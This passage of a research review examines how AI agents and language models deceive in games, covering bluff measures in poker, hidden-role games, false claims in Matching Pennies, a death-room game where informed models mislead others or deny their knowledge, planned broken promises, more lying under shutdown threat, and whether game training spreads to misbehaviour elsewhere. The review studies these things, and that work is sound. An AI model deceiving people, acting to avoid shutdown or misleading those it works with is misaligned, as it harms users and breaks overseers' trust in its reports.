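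This method can help rule out slips. If the sentence "I'll play my 9 and say it's a 5" raises the deception rate from 20% to 80%, the false claim probably came from that commitment and not from a mistake in the final answer. Human readers tended to agree with the method. In a sample from all five of the paper's games, a majority of readers predicted deception in 26% of excerpts that stopped just before the commitment and in 79% of those that included it.

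Searching the reasoning for suspicious words would not work as well. The researchers trained programs to spot these commitments in four of the games, then tested them on the fifth. Programs that used only the words did little better than chance. Those that used changes in the model's attention (which earlier parts of the text it was drawing on) did somewhat better.

Finding a commitment still doesn't explain why the model made it. A model might play a card that doesn't match because doing so shrinks its hand, without the choice depending on whether the opponent will believe the claim. To find out, the researchers would have to test whether it makes the same play when the opponent can see its cards.

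### What does the other player come to believe?

Another approach is to measure how an action changes the observer's beliefs. Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) did this in *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, using a game called Rescue the General. In its main version, four blue players try to drag a general to safety, one red player tries to find and kill the general, and one green player harvests trees. Blue and green players can't see anyone else's role, so the red player has a reason to act as if it had a different one.

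Suppose a player's true role is $*$. If an observer sees the player take action $a$ in situation $h$, the observer's belief in the true role changes by a factor of

$$\rho=\frac{\pi_*(a\mid h)}{\sum_z \pi_z(a\mid h)\,P(z)},$$

where $\pi_z(a\mid h)$ is the probability that a player with role $z$ would take this action, and $P(z)$ is the observer's earlier belief that the player has that role. A factor below 1 means that the action made the true role seem less likely.

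For example, a blue player might think there is a 20% chance that a stranger is red. If red players would shoot in this situation 60% of the time and others 10% of the time, seeing the stranger shoot raises the blue player's suspicion by a factor of 3, to 60%. If the stranger walks towards a tree instead, which red players do 10% of the time and others 40%, the suspicion falls to about 6%.

Aitchison and colleagues gave some red agents a bonus of $-\log\rho$ for each action, which rewarded them for hiding their role. These agents had to estimate what the other players had seen and how they would interpret it. Other red agents did not get this bonus. The researchers trained each type four times and measured how much probability blue players assigned to each player's true role.

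| | Average probability given to the true role |
|---|---|
| **Red agents with the deception bonus** | 0.617 (± 0.08) |
| **Red agents without it** | 0.707 (± 0.07) |
| **Guessing from the number of players in each role** | 0.659 |

The researchers conclude that the deceptive agents left blue players worse informed than if they had seen nothing. The averages fit this conclusion, but the margins of error are wide enough that either group's true average could be 0.659.

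Red agents without the bonus did not learn to deceive, even though the game hid their role. This counts against the idea that hidden information is enough to produce deception. Aitchison and colleagues suggest that deception may have been less useful to red agents than expected, or too hard to learn. Green agents, however, became more deceptive without any bonus. The researchers suspect that red agents were pretending to be green, so green agents had to look less green to avoid being shot by blue players.

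Researchers can use agents with a deception bonus to test whether a measure detects deception when there should be plenty of it. Here, the bonus rewarded agents for scoring well on the same measure, so a high score alone would prove little. The fall in blue players' accuracy is better evidence, but it could partly reflect concealment. To find out, researchers could check whether blue players became more confident in one particular wrong role.

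The same measure would work well in Kuhn poker. Suppose the first player holds a queen and checks. At equilibrium, a bet by the second player lowers the first player's belief that the second player has a jack from 1/2 to 1/4, so a bet with a jack has a factor of 1/2. The factor is always 1 with open cards, because the opponent already knows the card, and with blind cards, because the bettor's choice can't depend on a card they haven't seen. The measure would therefore detect no deception in either version, however often the agent bet its jacks. It would not show whether the agent bet because of the effect on the opponent's belief.

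Each of the measures in this section would also miss some real deception.

| What the researcher counts | Deception it would miss |
|---|---|
| **False bids in Liar's Dice** | A bluff that happens to be true |
| **Raises with an unpaired card below a 10** | A raise with an unpaired jack, meant to suggest a pair |
| **Bets with less than a 35% chance of winning, after the first public cards** | A bluff before any public cards appear |
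| **Cards that do not match the claim** | A true claim designed to provoke a challenge |
| **Changes in belief about a player's role** | A move that misleads others about where the general is |

### To a learner, a bluff is a favourable gamble

Better measures can show what an agent's bets do to its opponent, but there is a deeper difficulty in finding out why the agent makes them. Suppose an agent moves first in private-card Kuhn poker, has a jack, and faces an equilibrium opponent whose strategy never changes. If the agent bets, it wins 1 chip a third of the time and loses 2 the rest of the time. A simple learning program keeps an estimate $Q$ of what this bet is worth and adjusts it after each hand:

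$$Q\leftarrow Q+\eta\,(r-Q),$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\eta$ is a small number that controls the speed of learning. The opponent's card and beliefs don't appear in this calculation. If the experimenter replaced the opponent with a matched lottery, a random device with the same payoffs and odds, the program would learn the same value for the bet.

Dewey and colleagues trained DQN agents to exploit fixed copies of Solly, and point out that fixing the opponent turns the game into an ordinary single-agent decision problem. Solly's hidden digits and habits become part of the odds, as any fixed opponent's would. If a wild bid usually persuades Solly not to challenge, the DQN agent learns that the bid is a good gamble. In self-play, the odds change as the opponent adapts, but a program that learns only from rewards still has no direct information about what the opponent believes.

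These bets can still be deception. They mislead the opponent, and the agent learned to make them because misleading the opponent earned higher rewards. But that reason lies in the agent's training. The agent doesn't need to represent anyone's beliefs, and an identical agent could have learned to make the same bets from a lottery.

An opponent that acts at random has no beliefs to mislead. In one stage of the thesis on Leduc Hold'em, Začiragić trained agents against such an opponent. The DQN agent eventually won about 80% of its games, and the CFR agent won slightly more. The thesis's definition would count raises with weak cards as bluffs, but against this opponent they would be gambles that it would happen to fold.

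### What if the opponent can see the card?

A bluff depends on the opponent not knowing the bettor's card, while a gamble does not. This suggests a simple test for trained agents, which these studies have not run. The experimenter would stop the agent's learning, show its card to the opponent, tell the agent that the opponent has seen it, and check whether the agent then bets weak cards less often.

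In Kuhn poker, the test would work best with the second player. At equilibrium, a second player holding a jack bets one third of the time after a check. If the opponent can see the jack and plays well, betting loses one more chip than checking, so an agent whose bets depend on the card being hidden should stop betting jacks. An agent that bets them because it has learned the wrong odds, or because it always bets, may continue.

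For many agents, the experimenter can read the probability of a bet directly from the program. For language models, the experimenter would usually have to estimate it from repeated trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in that probability from one in three to one in six, the experimenter would need about 100 hands where the agent holds a jack with the card hidden, and another 100 with it shown. Training several agents separately would also be important, because thousands of hands from one agent can't show whether another would learn the same thing.

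The test should also include a meaningless signal, such as a message that the opponent has seen a card from a different deck. If the agent bets less after this message as well, it may just be reacting to something unfamiliar.

An agent that keeps betting after its card is revealed is hard to interpret if it has never played with revealed cards, because it may not have learned what the change means. A program that stores its strategy in a table would have no entry for the new situation. A neural network might have an input that is 1 when the opponent has seen the card and 0 otherwise. If that input was always 0 in training, the connections from it would still have their random starting values, and switching it on could raise the betting rate, lower it or leave it about the same. An unchanged rate would therefore not show that the agent was gambling, nor would a lower rate show that it was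 bluffing.

Including revealed cards in training could solve this, but it creates another problem. An agent that has lost many chips by betting jacks its opponent could see may have learned only that these bets have worse odds. It could then pass the test by treating hidden and revealed jacks as two different gambles.

A better approach would be to use other cards to teach the agent what the signal means. With a ten-card deck, for example, the experimenter could sometimes reveal any of the seven highest cards during training but never the lowest three. The agent could learn that opponents tend to call when they see a lower card and fold when they see a higher one. The test would then reveal one of the lowest three for the first time. If the agent stopped bluffing with these cards when they were revealed, it would have applied what it learned about its opponents to a bet it had never been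 punished for. This would be stronger evidence that its bluffs depend on what the opponent knows, although a network might also stop bluffing just by extending a pattern from similar cards.

Language models can take the test without extra training, because an experimenter can tell them that the opponent has seen their card. The experimenter should also ask the model whether the opponent knows the card. If the model answers correctly but keeps betting weak cards at the same rate, its bets probably don't depend on secrecy. If it stops betting weak cards, it may be following familiar poker advice, so the experimenter should repeat the test in an unfamiliar game without poker terms.

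A taste for risk could also explain a fall in betting, since an agent that likes risk has a reason to bet a hidden jack but not a revealed one. The experimenter could check by offering the agent the matched lottery. If it takes the lottery as readily as it bet the hidden jack, its bets may have had more to do with risk than with fooling the opponent.

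## How does deception by language models change with information, incentives and timing?

Language models follow written instructions, so a researcher can change one sentence about a game and see whether a model lies more or less. In several studies, researchers varied what the players could win, when a message arrived and what the other players knew, without telling the models to deceive.

### What happens when a lie cannot pay?

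In Taylor and Bergen's version of Matching Pennies, the model wins if both players make the same choice, and each win is worth 20 points. The model secretly chooses A or B and then writes a message to the other player, who chooses last. A model that has chosen A therefore gains if the other player believes it chose B, because that player will then choose A to avoid a match.

They compared this game with four variants. In Stag Hunt, both players do best if they both choose A, while B is a safe option that pays less. In Nihilism, nobody earns anything. A reversed version keeps the payoffs of Matching Pennies, but the other player chooses before the model writes its message, so the message can't affect the result. The last variant adds a reminder that lying is morally wrong. Each of 18 models played each version 144 times, and a message counted as false only if it clearly stated the wrong choice.

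Eleven models made false claims significantly more often in Matching Pennies than in Nihilism, and also more often than in the reversed version. The reminder significantly reduced false claims in eight models, and four made fewer in Stag Hunt.

The published test statistics for seven of the models are precise enough to recover the underlying rates. The table gives the share of games in which each model made a false claim.

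| Model | Matching Pennies | Nihilism | Reversed order | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Magistral Small** | 51% | 0% | 21% | 3% |
| **Claude 3 Sonnet** | 28% | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| **Llama 3.1 70B** | 28% | 3% | 3% | 10% |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 22% | 3% | 3% | 9% |
| **GPT-OSS 120B** | 22% | 1% | 0% | 1% |
| **Mistral Small 3.1** | 19% | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 16% | 1% | 0% | 0% |

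The reversed version is the most informative comparison because it changes only the timing. False claims fell by more than half in every row when they came too late to matter. If these models had just confused A and B when writing their messages, they would have made about as many false claims in either order. Magistral Small still made false claims in 21% of the reversed games, so their usefulness doesn't explain all of them.

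Most of these models were not very good at deceiving. If GPT-4 Turbo's other messages were all truthful, an opponent who believed everything it said would have won 84% of the games. A sender who wants to reveal nothing should make a false claim half the time, as Magistral Small did. Taylor and Bergen note this resemblance to ideal play but say that showing the models reason this way would take much stronger evidence. A sound opponent would ignore the message, so even an ideal sender could not profit from it.

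The Stag Hunt results show that a false message is not always deception. Across all models, there were 244 games in which a model said it would choose A (cooperate) but chose B (the safe option), and only 66 in which it said B but chose A. Taylor and Bergen suggest that the models were protecting themselves by promising to cooperate and then taking the safe option. But the safe option gives the same payoff whatever the other player does, so the models gained nothing from the false promise, and it does not fit the working definition of deception.

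The original instructions left out what the other player knew about the payoffs. In a follow-up with Llama 3 70B, Taylor and Bergen added a sentence saying that the other player could see both players' points. Although this sentence concerned the rules and left the model's choice secret, the model then made significantly fewer false claims in Matching Pennies. It may have treated a better-informed opponent as harder to fool, or it may just have been sensitive to the wording.

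Models that did better on two reasoning tests also tended to adjust their false claims more to the situation. The rank correlations were between 0.5 and 0.6 in four of the six comparisons and weaker in the other two. This doesn't show that reasoning causes deception, because models with more training in reasoning may also be better at following instructions, and the instructions were to earn as many points as possible.

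Eight of the 18 models, including GPT-4 Turbo and the Claude 3 family, date from 2024 or earlier, and the other ten from 2025. The rates in the table are therefore a poor guide to how often current models would make false claims in these games.

### One agent knows which room is deadly

Newer models deceived more often in a game with a random secret. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) put four language models on a platform with four rooms around it. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth, chosen at random, is a "death room". Only one agent, the informed agent, learns which room is deadly. The agents talk for 35 seconds, then have another 35 seconds to choose their rooms while still talking.

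An agent alone in a food room earns 2 points. Two agents that share one earn 1 point each, and three or more earn nothing. An agent that enters the death room loses 1 point. The informed agent is told to earn as many points as possible, and is neither told to deceive nor forbidden to.

This game is not zero-sum. If each agent takes a different room, three earn 2 points and one loses 1, for a total of 5. If everyone avoids the death room, they do best when two agents share a room and the other two each have their own, for a total of 6. The group therefore gains when the informed agent tells the truth, but that agent may have to share. If all four are equally likely to share, the informed agent averages 1.5 points after an honest warning, compared with 2 if it keeps quiet and someone else takes the death room.

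Casey and colleagues tested eight models in 392 games, and each model was the informed agent in 49 of them. Three other language models labelled the messages, and fixed rules turned the labels into categories of behaviour. The informed agent was deceptive in 73% of the games.

That figure depends on a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. Casey and colleagues treat an informed agent as deceptive if it neither shares what it knows nor uses it to help the others. Their "withheld" category covers agents that stayed silent and agents that went along with someone else's plan to send a player to the death room. The table shows how much this category matters.

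| Informed model | Deceptive | Deceptive, leaving out "withheld" |
|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 100% | 90% |
| **Claude Fable 5** | 100% | 82% |
| **Grok 4.6** | 100% | 31% |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 90% | 51% |
| **GLM-5.2** | 78% | 33% |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 59% | 35% |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 49% | 6% |
| **GPT-5.6 Terra** | 6% | 6% |
| **All eight** | 73% | 42% |

In nearly all the games that remain in the second column, the informed agent proposed the death room to another player. In one game, Claude Opus 5 claimed a safe room for itself and suggested a "simple plan" with one agent in each room, which sent another player to the death room. It said nothing false about the rooms, but the plan implied that they were equally good as far as it knew, and the plan worked only if the other player believed this. That fits the working definition of deception, while silence by itself does not.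 Some of the "withheld" games would also qualify, since publicly agreeing to a plan can mislead people.

Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 scored the same under the broad definition, though Grok mostly went along with others' proposals and Opus usually made them. More capable models were no more honest than smaller ones from the same company. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest of the three GPT models, was deceptive far more often than GPT-5.6 Terra, the second strongest.

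The informed agent may also have sometimes concealed the truth because it thought it had to, rather than to gain an advantage. The message naming the death room was marked as private, and the agent's instructions stated that the others did not know it had this information. In one game, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote in its private notes that revealing what it knew "could be risky/against rules", although no rule forbade it.

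### Telling the others that somebody knows

A small change in what the three uninformed agents knew had a large effect. In a second version, Casey and colleagues told them that one player knew which room was deadly, without saying who. They also told the informed agent that the others knew this. The deadly room was still chosen at random, and its location was still secret.

Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 90% to 0% and Claude Opus 5 from 100% to 18%, while Claude Fable 5 and Grok 4.6 remained highly deceptive. Over all 392 games, the informed agent was honest in 229, up from about 80.

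However, false statements became much more common. Outright falsehood was the informed agent's main form of deception in only one game of the original version, but in 42 games of the new version. Grok 4.6 was the informed agent in 28 of those games. In 39 of the 42, the agent denied having the information when someone asked.

This probably happened because the others had started asking. When nobody suspects that anyone is informed, an agent can mislead them without saying anything false. Once asked directly, it must either admit what it knows or deny it. The change therefore made the models more deceptive if only false statements count, but less deceptive if silence and harmful proposals count too.

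Casey and colleagues suspect that this questioning caused much of the change, but their experiment can't confirm it, because they edited both sets of instructions at once. The informed agent might have become more honest before anyone asked, just from reading that the others knew somebody had the secret. A researcher could test this by changing only the informed agent's instructions in one version and only the others' in another.

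The new version also made honesty more effective. In the original version, at least one agent entered the death room in 88% of the games where the informed agent was honest. The other agents had no reason to think that anyone could know which room was deadly, and their instructions said that looking at the rooms would not reveal it, so many suspected a trick. Agents who openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room 44% of the time, compared with 21% for those who did not. In the new version, where the agents knew that one of them was informed, an agent entered the death room in only one of the 229 honest games.

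In the original version of the game, the informed agent had little incentive to deceive, because the others often didn't believe it when it told the truth. It had a food room to itself in 91% of games, with little difference between honest and deceptive agents.

In a separate test, honesty lowered the informed agent's score by more. Casey and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B as the informed agent and pushed it towards honesty by adjusting its internal activity while it wrote. The strongest adjustment cut its deception rate from 86% to 0% and its average score from 1.80 to 1.27 points. The other players were copies of Gemma 4 31B, which mostly believed the warnings and took the safe rooms quickly. The incentive to deceive in this game therefore depends on how readily the other players believe a warning, as well as on the payoffs.

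### Do higher stakes change the models' behaviour?

Making the harm sound worse had much less effect. In a third version, Casey and colleagues told the informed agent that anyone who entered the death room would be permanently eliminated. The others did not see this sentence, and the points stayed the same. Claude Opus 5's deception rate fell from 100% to 76%, but every other model stayed within ten percentage points of its original rate.

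Most of the models may have given little weight to harm to other players. Or they may not have taken the added sentence seriously, since the "death" was still an event in a game and the victim still lost only one point. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

*Lying to Win* (2026) tested models with and without a threat of shutdown. Deception was absent at baseline, but under the threat it reached 27% in one model and 42% in another. Together with the death-room result, this could suggest that models respond more to threats against themselves than to harm to others, though the comparison is weak because the two studies used different games and models. Shutdown threats are also unusual in game instructions, so a model might react to the drama of the threat as much as to the incentive.

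### Do models plan their lies?

Models often state in advance that they will say one thing and do another. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play six well-known games for ten rounds each. In every round, each agent wrote a private plan, publicly announced what it would do, and then chose its action after seeing all the announcements. The agents then saw everyone's actions and rated how much they trusted each other. The payoffs followed fixed rules that all the agents knew, so the games had no chance moves, and the only secrets were the agents' own plans and choices.

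Shi and colleagues measure two gaps. An agent breaks its commitment if its action differs from its announcement. The broken commitment counts as premeditated if the announcement also differed from the private plan. The premeditation rate is

$$\frac{\text{broken commitments where the announcement also differed from the plan}}{\text{all broken commitments}}.$$

In groups where every player was the same model, the rate of broken commitments varied widely between games. Claude Opus 4.6 broke none of its commitments in one game and 61.9% in another. Llama 4 Maverick's rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.6%. GPT-5.2 broke 96.7% of its commitments in one game and 15.3% in another. Where commitments were broken most often, more than 90% of the breaches were premeditated.

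GPT-5.2 was an exception in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which one player has to make a sacrifice or everybody loses. Only 4.5% of its broken commitments there were premeditated. It usually planned to do what it announced, then changed its plan after reading the others' announcements. A researcher who compared only announcements and actions would mistake these changes of plan for lies.

The premeditation rates may be somewhat inflated. The instructions asked each agent separately what it planned to do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the answers could differ. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect the process that produced the choice.

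A planned false announcement does not always exploit other players. In the Diner's Dilemma, five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each player does better by ordering the expensive meal whatever the others do, but everyone earns 3 points if they all order cheap meals and only 2 if they all order expensive ones. The GPT-5.2 agents broke nearly all their commitments and ended up with expensive meals and 2 points each. The Llama agents also broke nearly all of theirs, but by announcing expensive meals and ordering cheap ones, and they averaged 2.99 points. It is hard to see how misleading the other players helped them.

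### Lies over repeated rounds

The agents learned after every round who had kept their word, so Shi and colleagues could also see whether lying continued once the others had noticed it. In groups of Claude agents playing the Diner's Dilemma, the share of false announcements fell from 100% in the first round to 6% in the second, then later settled between 12% and 28%. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, GPT-5.2's share rose from 10% in the first round to more than 30% by the fifth.

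How often the models deceived also depended on the other players. In groups of GPT-5.2 agents, at least 90% of announcements in the Diner's Dilemma were false in every round. When GPT-5.2 and Claude played together, both began by announcing cheap meals and ordering expensive ones about 90% of the time. By the fourth round, both still ordered expensive meals but announced them truthfully.

Llama did badly in mixed groups because it tended to treat announcements as commitments. When a single Llama agent announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents, it averaged 0.82 points per round, while the others averaged 2.37. With four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02, while the others averaged 2.62. It did even worse when it announced last and could read the others' announcements first.

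False announcements worked because someone believed them, as in Matching Pennies. The Llama agent saw the results after each round but kept losing for all ten rounds.

### Choosing to be the traitor

*LieCraft* (Olson, Ratzlaff and colleagues, 2026) lets models choose a role that requires deception, whereas the informed agent in the death-room game does not choose whether it gets the secret. Each of the five players secretly chooses to be a Cooperator, who tries to complete missions and identify traitors, or a Defector, who tries to sabotage the missions without being caught. In each round, every player contributes a card, and the players see the shuffled cards without knowing who played which. They then discuss what happened.

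The cards are random, so an honest player sometimes has to play a harmful one. Olson and colleagues calculate that five Cooperators who play as well as possible have about a 9% chance of producing three harmful cards in a mission. A lone Defector normally needs the same number for the sabotage bonus, and can therefore blame the cards, much as someone who lies about a private die roll can blame luck. Olson and colleagues did not vary how much luck the game involved, so we can't tell from their results whether being able to blame the cards encouraged anyone to defect.

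Twelve models from 2024 or 2025 played more than 1,000 games. Their rates of choosing to be a Defector ranged from 5% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 80% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A Defector has to hide what it is doing to get the full reward, though choosing the role isn't itself deception. The models mostly hid their actions by steering the discussion or blaming others. Outright falsehoods made up at most 9% of any model's successful deceptive talk, as judged by GPT-4o.

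When Olson and colleagues multiplied all the rewards by ten, most models changed their choice of role very little. A sensible player would do the same, since the better role stays the better one. Some models responded more when only the reward for catching a Defector changed. That change affects which role is worth choosing, so it is a better test of whether models respond to incentives.

### Do the models know that they are playing a game?

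A model might lie in these experiments because it recognises a game in which people are supposed to lie. Olson and colleagues describe this as a "magic circle", a space in which players agree to suspend ordinary social rules. If so, the results may not predict how the models would behave in other settings.

They tried to address this by writing ten versions of their game with the same rules but different stories. One is a fantasy adventure, and others involve hospitals, insurance claims or the police. The table shows how often some of the models chose to be Defectors.

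| Model | Fantasy story | Insurance story | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 2.5 Flash** | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| **Gemma 3 27B** | 15% | 0% | 47% |
| **Gemma 3 12B** | 8% | 24% | 27% |
| **Qwen 2.5** | 88% | 5% | 22% |
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 24% | 0% | 5% |

If models were more willing to deceive when the game was obvious, they should defect most in the fantasy story. Nine of the 12 models did defect more there than they did on average, and the difference was very large for Qwen 2.5, but the other three defected less. The stories also differ in who gets hurt, so a model might refuse to cheat insurance customers for moral reasons even if it recognizes that it is playing a game. Every version has points, secret roles and votes, so all of them are fairly easy to recognize as games.

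Matching Pennies and Stag Hunt appear in many textbooks, so the models may have memorised strategies for them. Taylor and Bergen accept this possibility, although they think the version with free-form messages is much less common in training data. The objection applies less to their comparison between the two orders of play than to their comparison between Matching Pennies and Nihilism, because a model that recognises Matching Pennies in one order should recognise it in the other.

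Recognising a test could have the opposite effect from recognising a game. Casey and colleagues expect a model that suspects it is being evaluated to deceive less, which would make the deception rates they measured too low. This is plausible, but they did not test it. A model might equally assume that the evaluation measures how well it plays, and deceive more to score well.

A model's recognition that it is playing a game is a bigger problem for the overall deception rates than for the differences between conditions. If a model treats both versions of the death-room game as a game, this alone can't explain why it deceives in 90% of one and none of the other. But telling the players that one of them holds a secret also makes the game more like Werewolf or Mafia, party games in which players accuse each other and the guilty ones deny everything. Some of the false denials might come from that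 resemblance.

A researcher could check whether recognizing a test explains the change in deception by asking the models, after the game, what they thought the situation was. If deception changed by the same amount in models that suspected a test and models that did not, recognition would be a less likely explanation. This evidence would not be conclusive, because a model may not accurately report what influenced it.

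### What has been separated from what?

These experiments show that the timing of a message and what others know about a secret can change how often models deceive, even when the payoffs stay the same. The evidence on payoffs is less clear, because Nihilism removes both the conflict between the players and every other reason to care about the result. None of the studies changed whether the game involved chance.

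| Study | Chance moves | Hidden information | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Taylor and Bergen** | None | The model's choice | Payoffs, order of play, a reminder about lying |
| **Casey and colleagues** | A random deadly room | The room's location | Whether others knew that someone was informed, the stated harm |
| **Shi and colleagues** | None | Private plans and choices | The game, the round, the other players |
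| **Olson and colleagues** | Random cards | Roles, and who played each card | The story, the size of the rewards |

Language models made false claims in both studies without chance moves, but these studies do not show how much chance adds when it is present. Casey and colleagues report higher rates than most of those from Matching Pennies, but they used newer models, a broader definition and a game with four talking players instead of two.

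The death-room game comes closest to testing hidden information, but in all three versions the deadly room was chosen at random and its location was secret. Casey and colleagues did not run a version in which everybody knew the location, or one in which nobody did. They also did not have a player choose the deadly room in secret, which would have removed the random draw but kept the hidden information.

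## Does practice in bluffing games carry over to deception elsewhere?

Training a language model on poker could make it better at deceiving when a game rewards deception, or more willing to deceive outside the game. Winning more hands would at most be evidence of the first change. To detect the second, a researcher would need a test of honesty unrelated to poker.

The language models described so far had no special training in the games they played. Several research groups now train models on such games, mostly because they hope to improve the models' general reasoning.

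### Training on one game at a time

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a negotiation game in which two players trade resources, such as wheat and wood, that are worth different amounts to each. The instructions tell the model which player it is. On each turn, it writes its reasoning and then its move. It gets a reward of 1 for winning, $-1$ for losing and 0 for a draw.

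Some positions are easier to win from than others, so the training program keeps a running average $b$ of the rewards for each player in each game. It compares every new result with that average:

$$b\leftarrow 0.95\,b+0.05\,R,\qquad A=R-b.$$

The program makes everything the model wrote as that player more likely if $A$ is positive and less likely if $A$ is negative. For example, a model that wins 60% of its games as first player and loses the rest has an average of about 0.2, so $A$ is about 0.8 for a win and $-1.2$ for a loss. When Liu and colleagues left out these separate averages, the model gradually stopped writing any reasoning.

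The models are rewarded for winning a match of several hands, not for bluffing or for the number of chips they win, so a player who is behind has a reason to gamble on weak cards. Liu and colleagues report how often their models won at Kuhn poker but not how often they bluffed. In one published example, a model holding a jack considers betting to exploit an opponent's "aggressive calling pattern". This is a poor reason to bluff, because a bet with a jack wins only if the opponent folds.

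They trained a separate copy of the model Qwen3-4B-Base on each game, and another copy on all three. They then gave the models eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and had them play several unfamiliar games. These games included Pig, the dice game described earlier, and Truth and Deception. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other, who asks questions and then guesses.

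| Training | Average on reasoning tests | Wins at Pig against Gemini 2.0 Flash | Wins at Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 34.0% | 0.2% | 49.6% |
| **Tic-tac-toe** | 41.3% | 97.6% | 79.9% |
| **Kuhn poker** | 43.4% | 98.8% | 81.6% |
| **Negotiation** | 40.0% | 98.6% | 82.8% |
| **All three** | 44.5% | 99.8% | 84.0% |

Tic-tac-toe has no hidden information or chance moves, yet training on it improved results at the lying game almost as much as training on poker did. At win rates near 80%, a researcher would need more than 8,000 games per model to have a good chance of detecting a true difference of 1.7 percentage points. Much of the improvement may come from learning to follow instructions and make valid moves, since a standard instruction-tuned model won 97.6% of its games of Pig and 75.5% of its games of Truth and Deception without this training.

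Liu and colleagues also had the three single-game models play each other. The poker model won 91.7% of its games at Pig but only 45.4% at Truth and Deception, the lowest of the three. The negotiation model did best at Truth and Deception, with 55.8%. If practice at poker carried over to these games, it seems to have helped more with judging odds than with lying. The Pig results are odd, though, because the negotiation model won 1.1% of its games against the other two models but 98.6% against Gemini, which must have played extremely badly.

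The rules of Truth and Deception require one player to mislead the other, so a model that lies well in the game is following its instructions. Even a large advantage at the game would therefore not show that the model had become less honest. The win rates also combine skill at misleading with skill at spotting the truth. Liu and colleagues did not test honesty outside the games.

### More games, but still no test of honesty

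Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *STRATAGEM*, used the same three games but also rewarded the quality of the model's reasoning. GPT-4 gives each game a score $\varphi$ from 0 to 1 for reasoning that would be useful elsewhere, and a score $\psi$ from $-1$ to 1 for reasoning that develops over the game. The training program then replaces $A$ with

$$A\varphi+0.2\psi.$$

If $\varphi$ is 0, the result of the game has no effect on what the model learns. In one of the paper's examples of reasoning that should score close to 0, a player with the lowest card folds because a bet usually indicates strength. But a player has to understand that bets usually indicate strength to see why a bluff works. The method could therefore weaken training in how opponents interpret bets, although $\psi$ partly rewards adapting to an opponent's behaviour.

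The resulting model won 80% of its games of Truth and Deception against Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared with 72% for a model trained by the original method. Feng and colleagues say these results come from ten matches per game, so the difference is less than one match. Their other tests covered mathematics, general reasoning and programming.

In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models write new games from three templates, one each for board games, betting games with hidden cards, and negotiations with private values. This produced 26 new games and, with the originals, 336 variants. A small model first learned to imitate a larger model playing these games, then improved by self-play.

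The small model's average score on 13 reasoning tests rose from 45.5% to 62.5% after it imitated a large model on games, and to 64.9% after self-play. Imitating the same large model on non-game problems raised the average to 60.8%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on games. The tests cover areas such as mathematics, logic and factual knowledge, and none measures honesty.

### Testing game-trained models outside the game

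He, Li and colleagues (2026) came closest to a direct test in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models*. They trained Qwen3 models on three games with secret roles, including Werewolf. In each game, a majority tries to identify a hidden minority that tries to avoid discovery. The models first imitated winning players, then practised with a reward that depended only on winning or losing.

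Practice helped the models find hidden players, including against an unfamiliar opponent, but it helped them stay hidden only against Gemma 3 27B, the model they had practised against. The table gives the 4-billion-parameter model's win rates in six games, including three it had not trained on.

| Task and opponent | After imitation only | After practice as well |
|---|---|---|
| **Finding hidden players, against Gemma 3 27B** | 44.4% | 61.1% |
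| **Finding hidden players, against Qwen3.8-27B** | 40.8% | 57.2% |
| **Staying hidden, against Gemma 3 27B** | 51.9% | 74.4% |
| **Staying hidden, against Qwen3.8-27B** | 37.5% | 37.5% |

The model may have learned which lies Gemma tended to believe, much as a liar in Matching Pennies can exploit an opponent's habits. He and colleagues also rated their models on 17 competitive games. The models' ratings rose in games with hidden roles but did not change significantly in bluffing games. So practice at one kind of deception did not clearly help even in another kind of game.

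To test whether deception or restraint learned in the games carries over, they also ran the models on AI-LieDar, a set of conversations in which an assistant has an incentive to hide unfavourable information. As in the death-room game, counting only false statements would miss models that mislead people by being evasive.

Even if training changed how often the models misled people in these conversations, practice at deceiving might not be the cause. Members of the majority in the training games benefit from sharing information, and He and colleagues found that trained agents shared it more openly. The test compared models at different stages of training on secret-role games. To find out whether the secret roles mattered, a researcher would also need a model trained on similar games without them.

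### Would permission keep bluffing inside the game?

Bluffing could plausibly carry over to other tasks, because training on a game changes the same network that the model uses for everything else. *SPIRAL* updated all of the model's parameters and did not penalise it for moving away from its original behaviour. If misleading an opponent often earns a reward, training may strengthen a general tendency to mislead people when doing so is advantageous. The improvements in mathematics show that training on games can affect what a model does elsewhere, though a model that reasons better isn't necessarily less honest.

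The argument against carryover is that a bluff belongs to a setting with obvious signs, such as cards and chips, and rules that permit it. *Multi-agent KTO* (2025), which describes a model trained to play Werewolf, compares the model's deception to bluffing in poker and calls it "fundamentally different from real-world deception". It also recommends keeping these abilities confined to games, though that is not evidence that they will stay there.

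The kind of bluff probably matters too. In Kuhn poker, a player bluffs by betting, without saying anything false. A Werewolf player may have to invent an alibi, which is much more like lying in ordinary conversation, so training on Werewolf may well affect honesty more than training on Kuhn poker. Self-play also exposes the model to its own bluffs, so it might learn to be more suspicious of others without becoming more deceptive.

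Some of the best evidence on whether permission matters comes from programming. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models (trained them further on a small, specialised dataset) to write code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then behaved badly in unrelated conversations, such as by giving harmful advice. Models fine-tuned on secure code did not. In another control dataset, users asked for the insecure code for a computer security class, and this prevented the broader misbehaviour.

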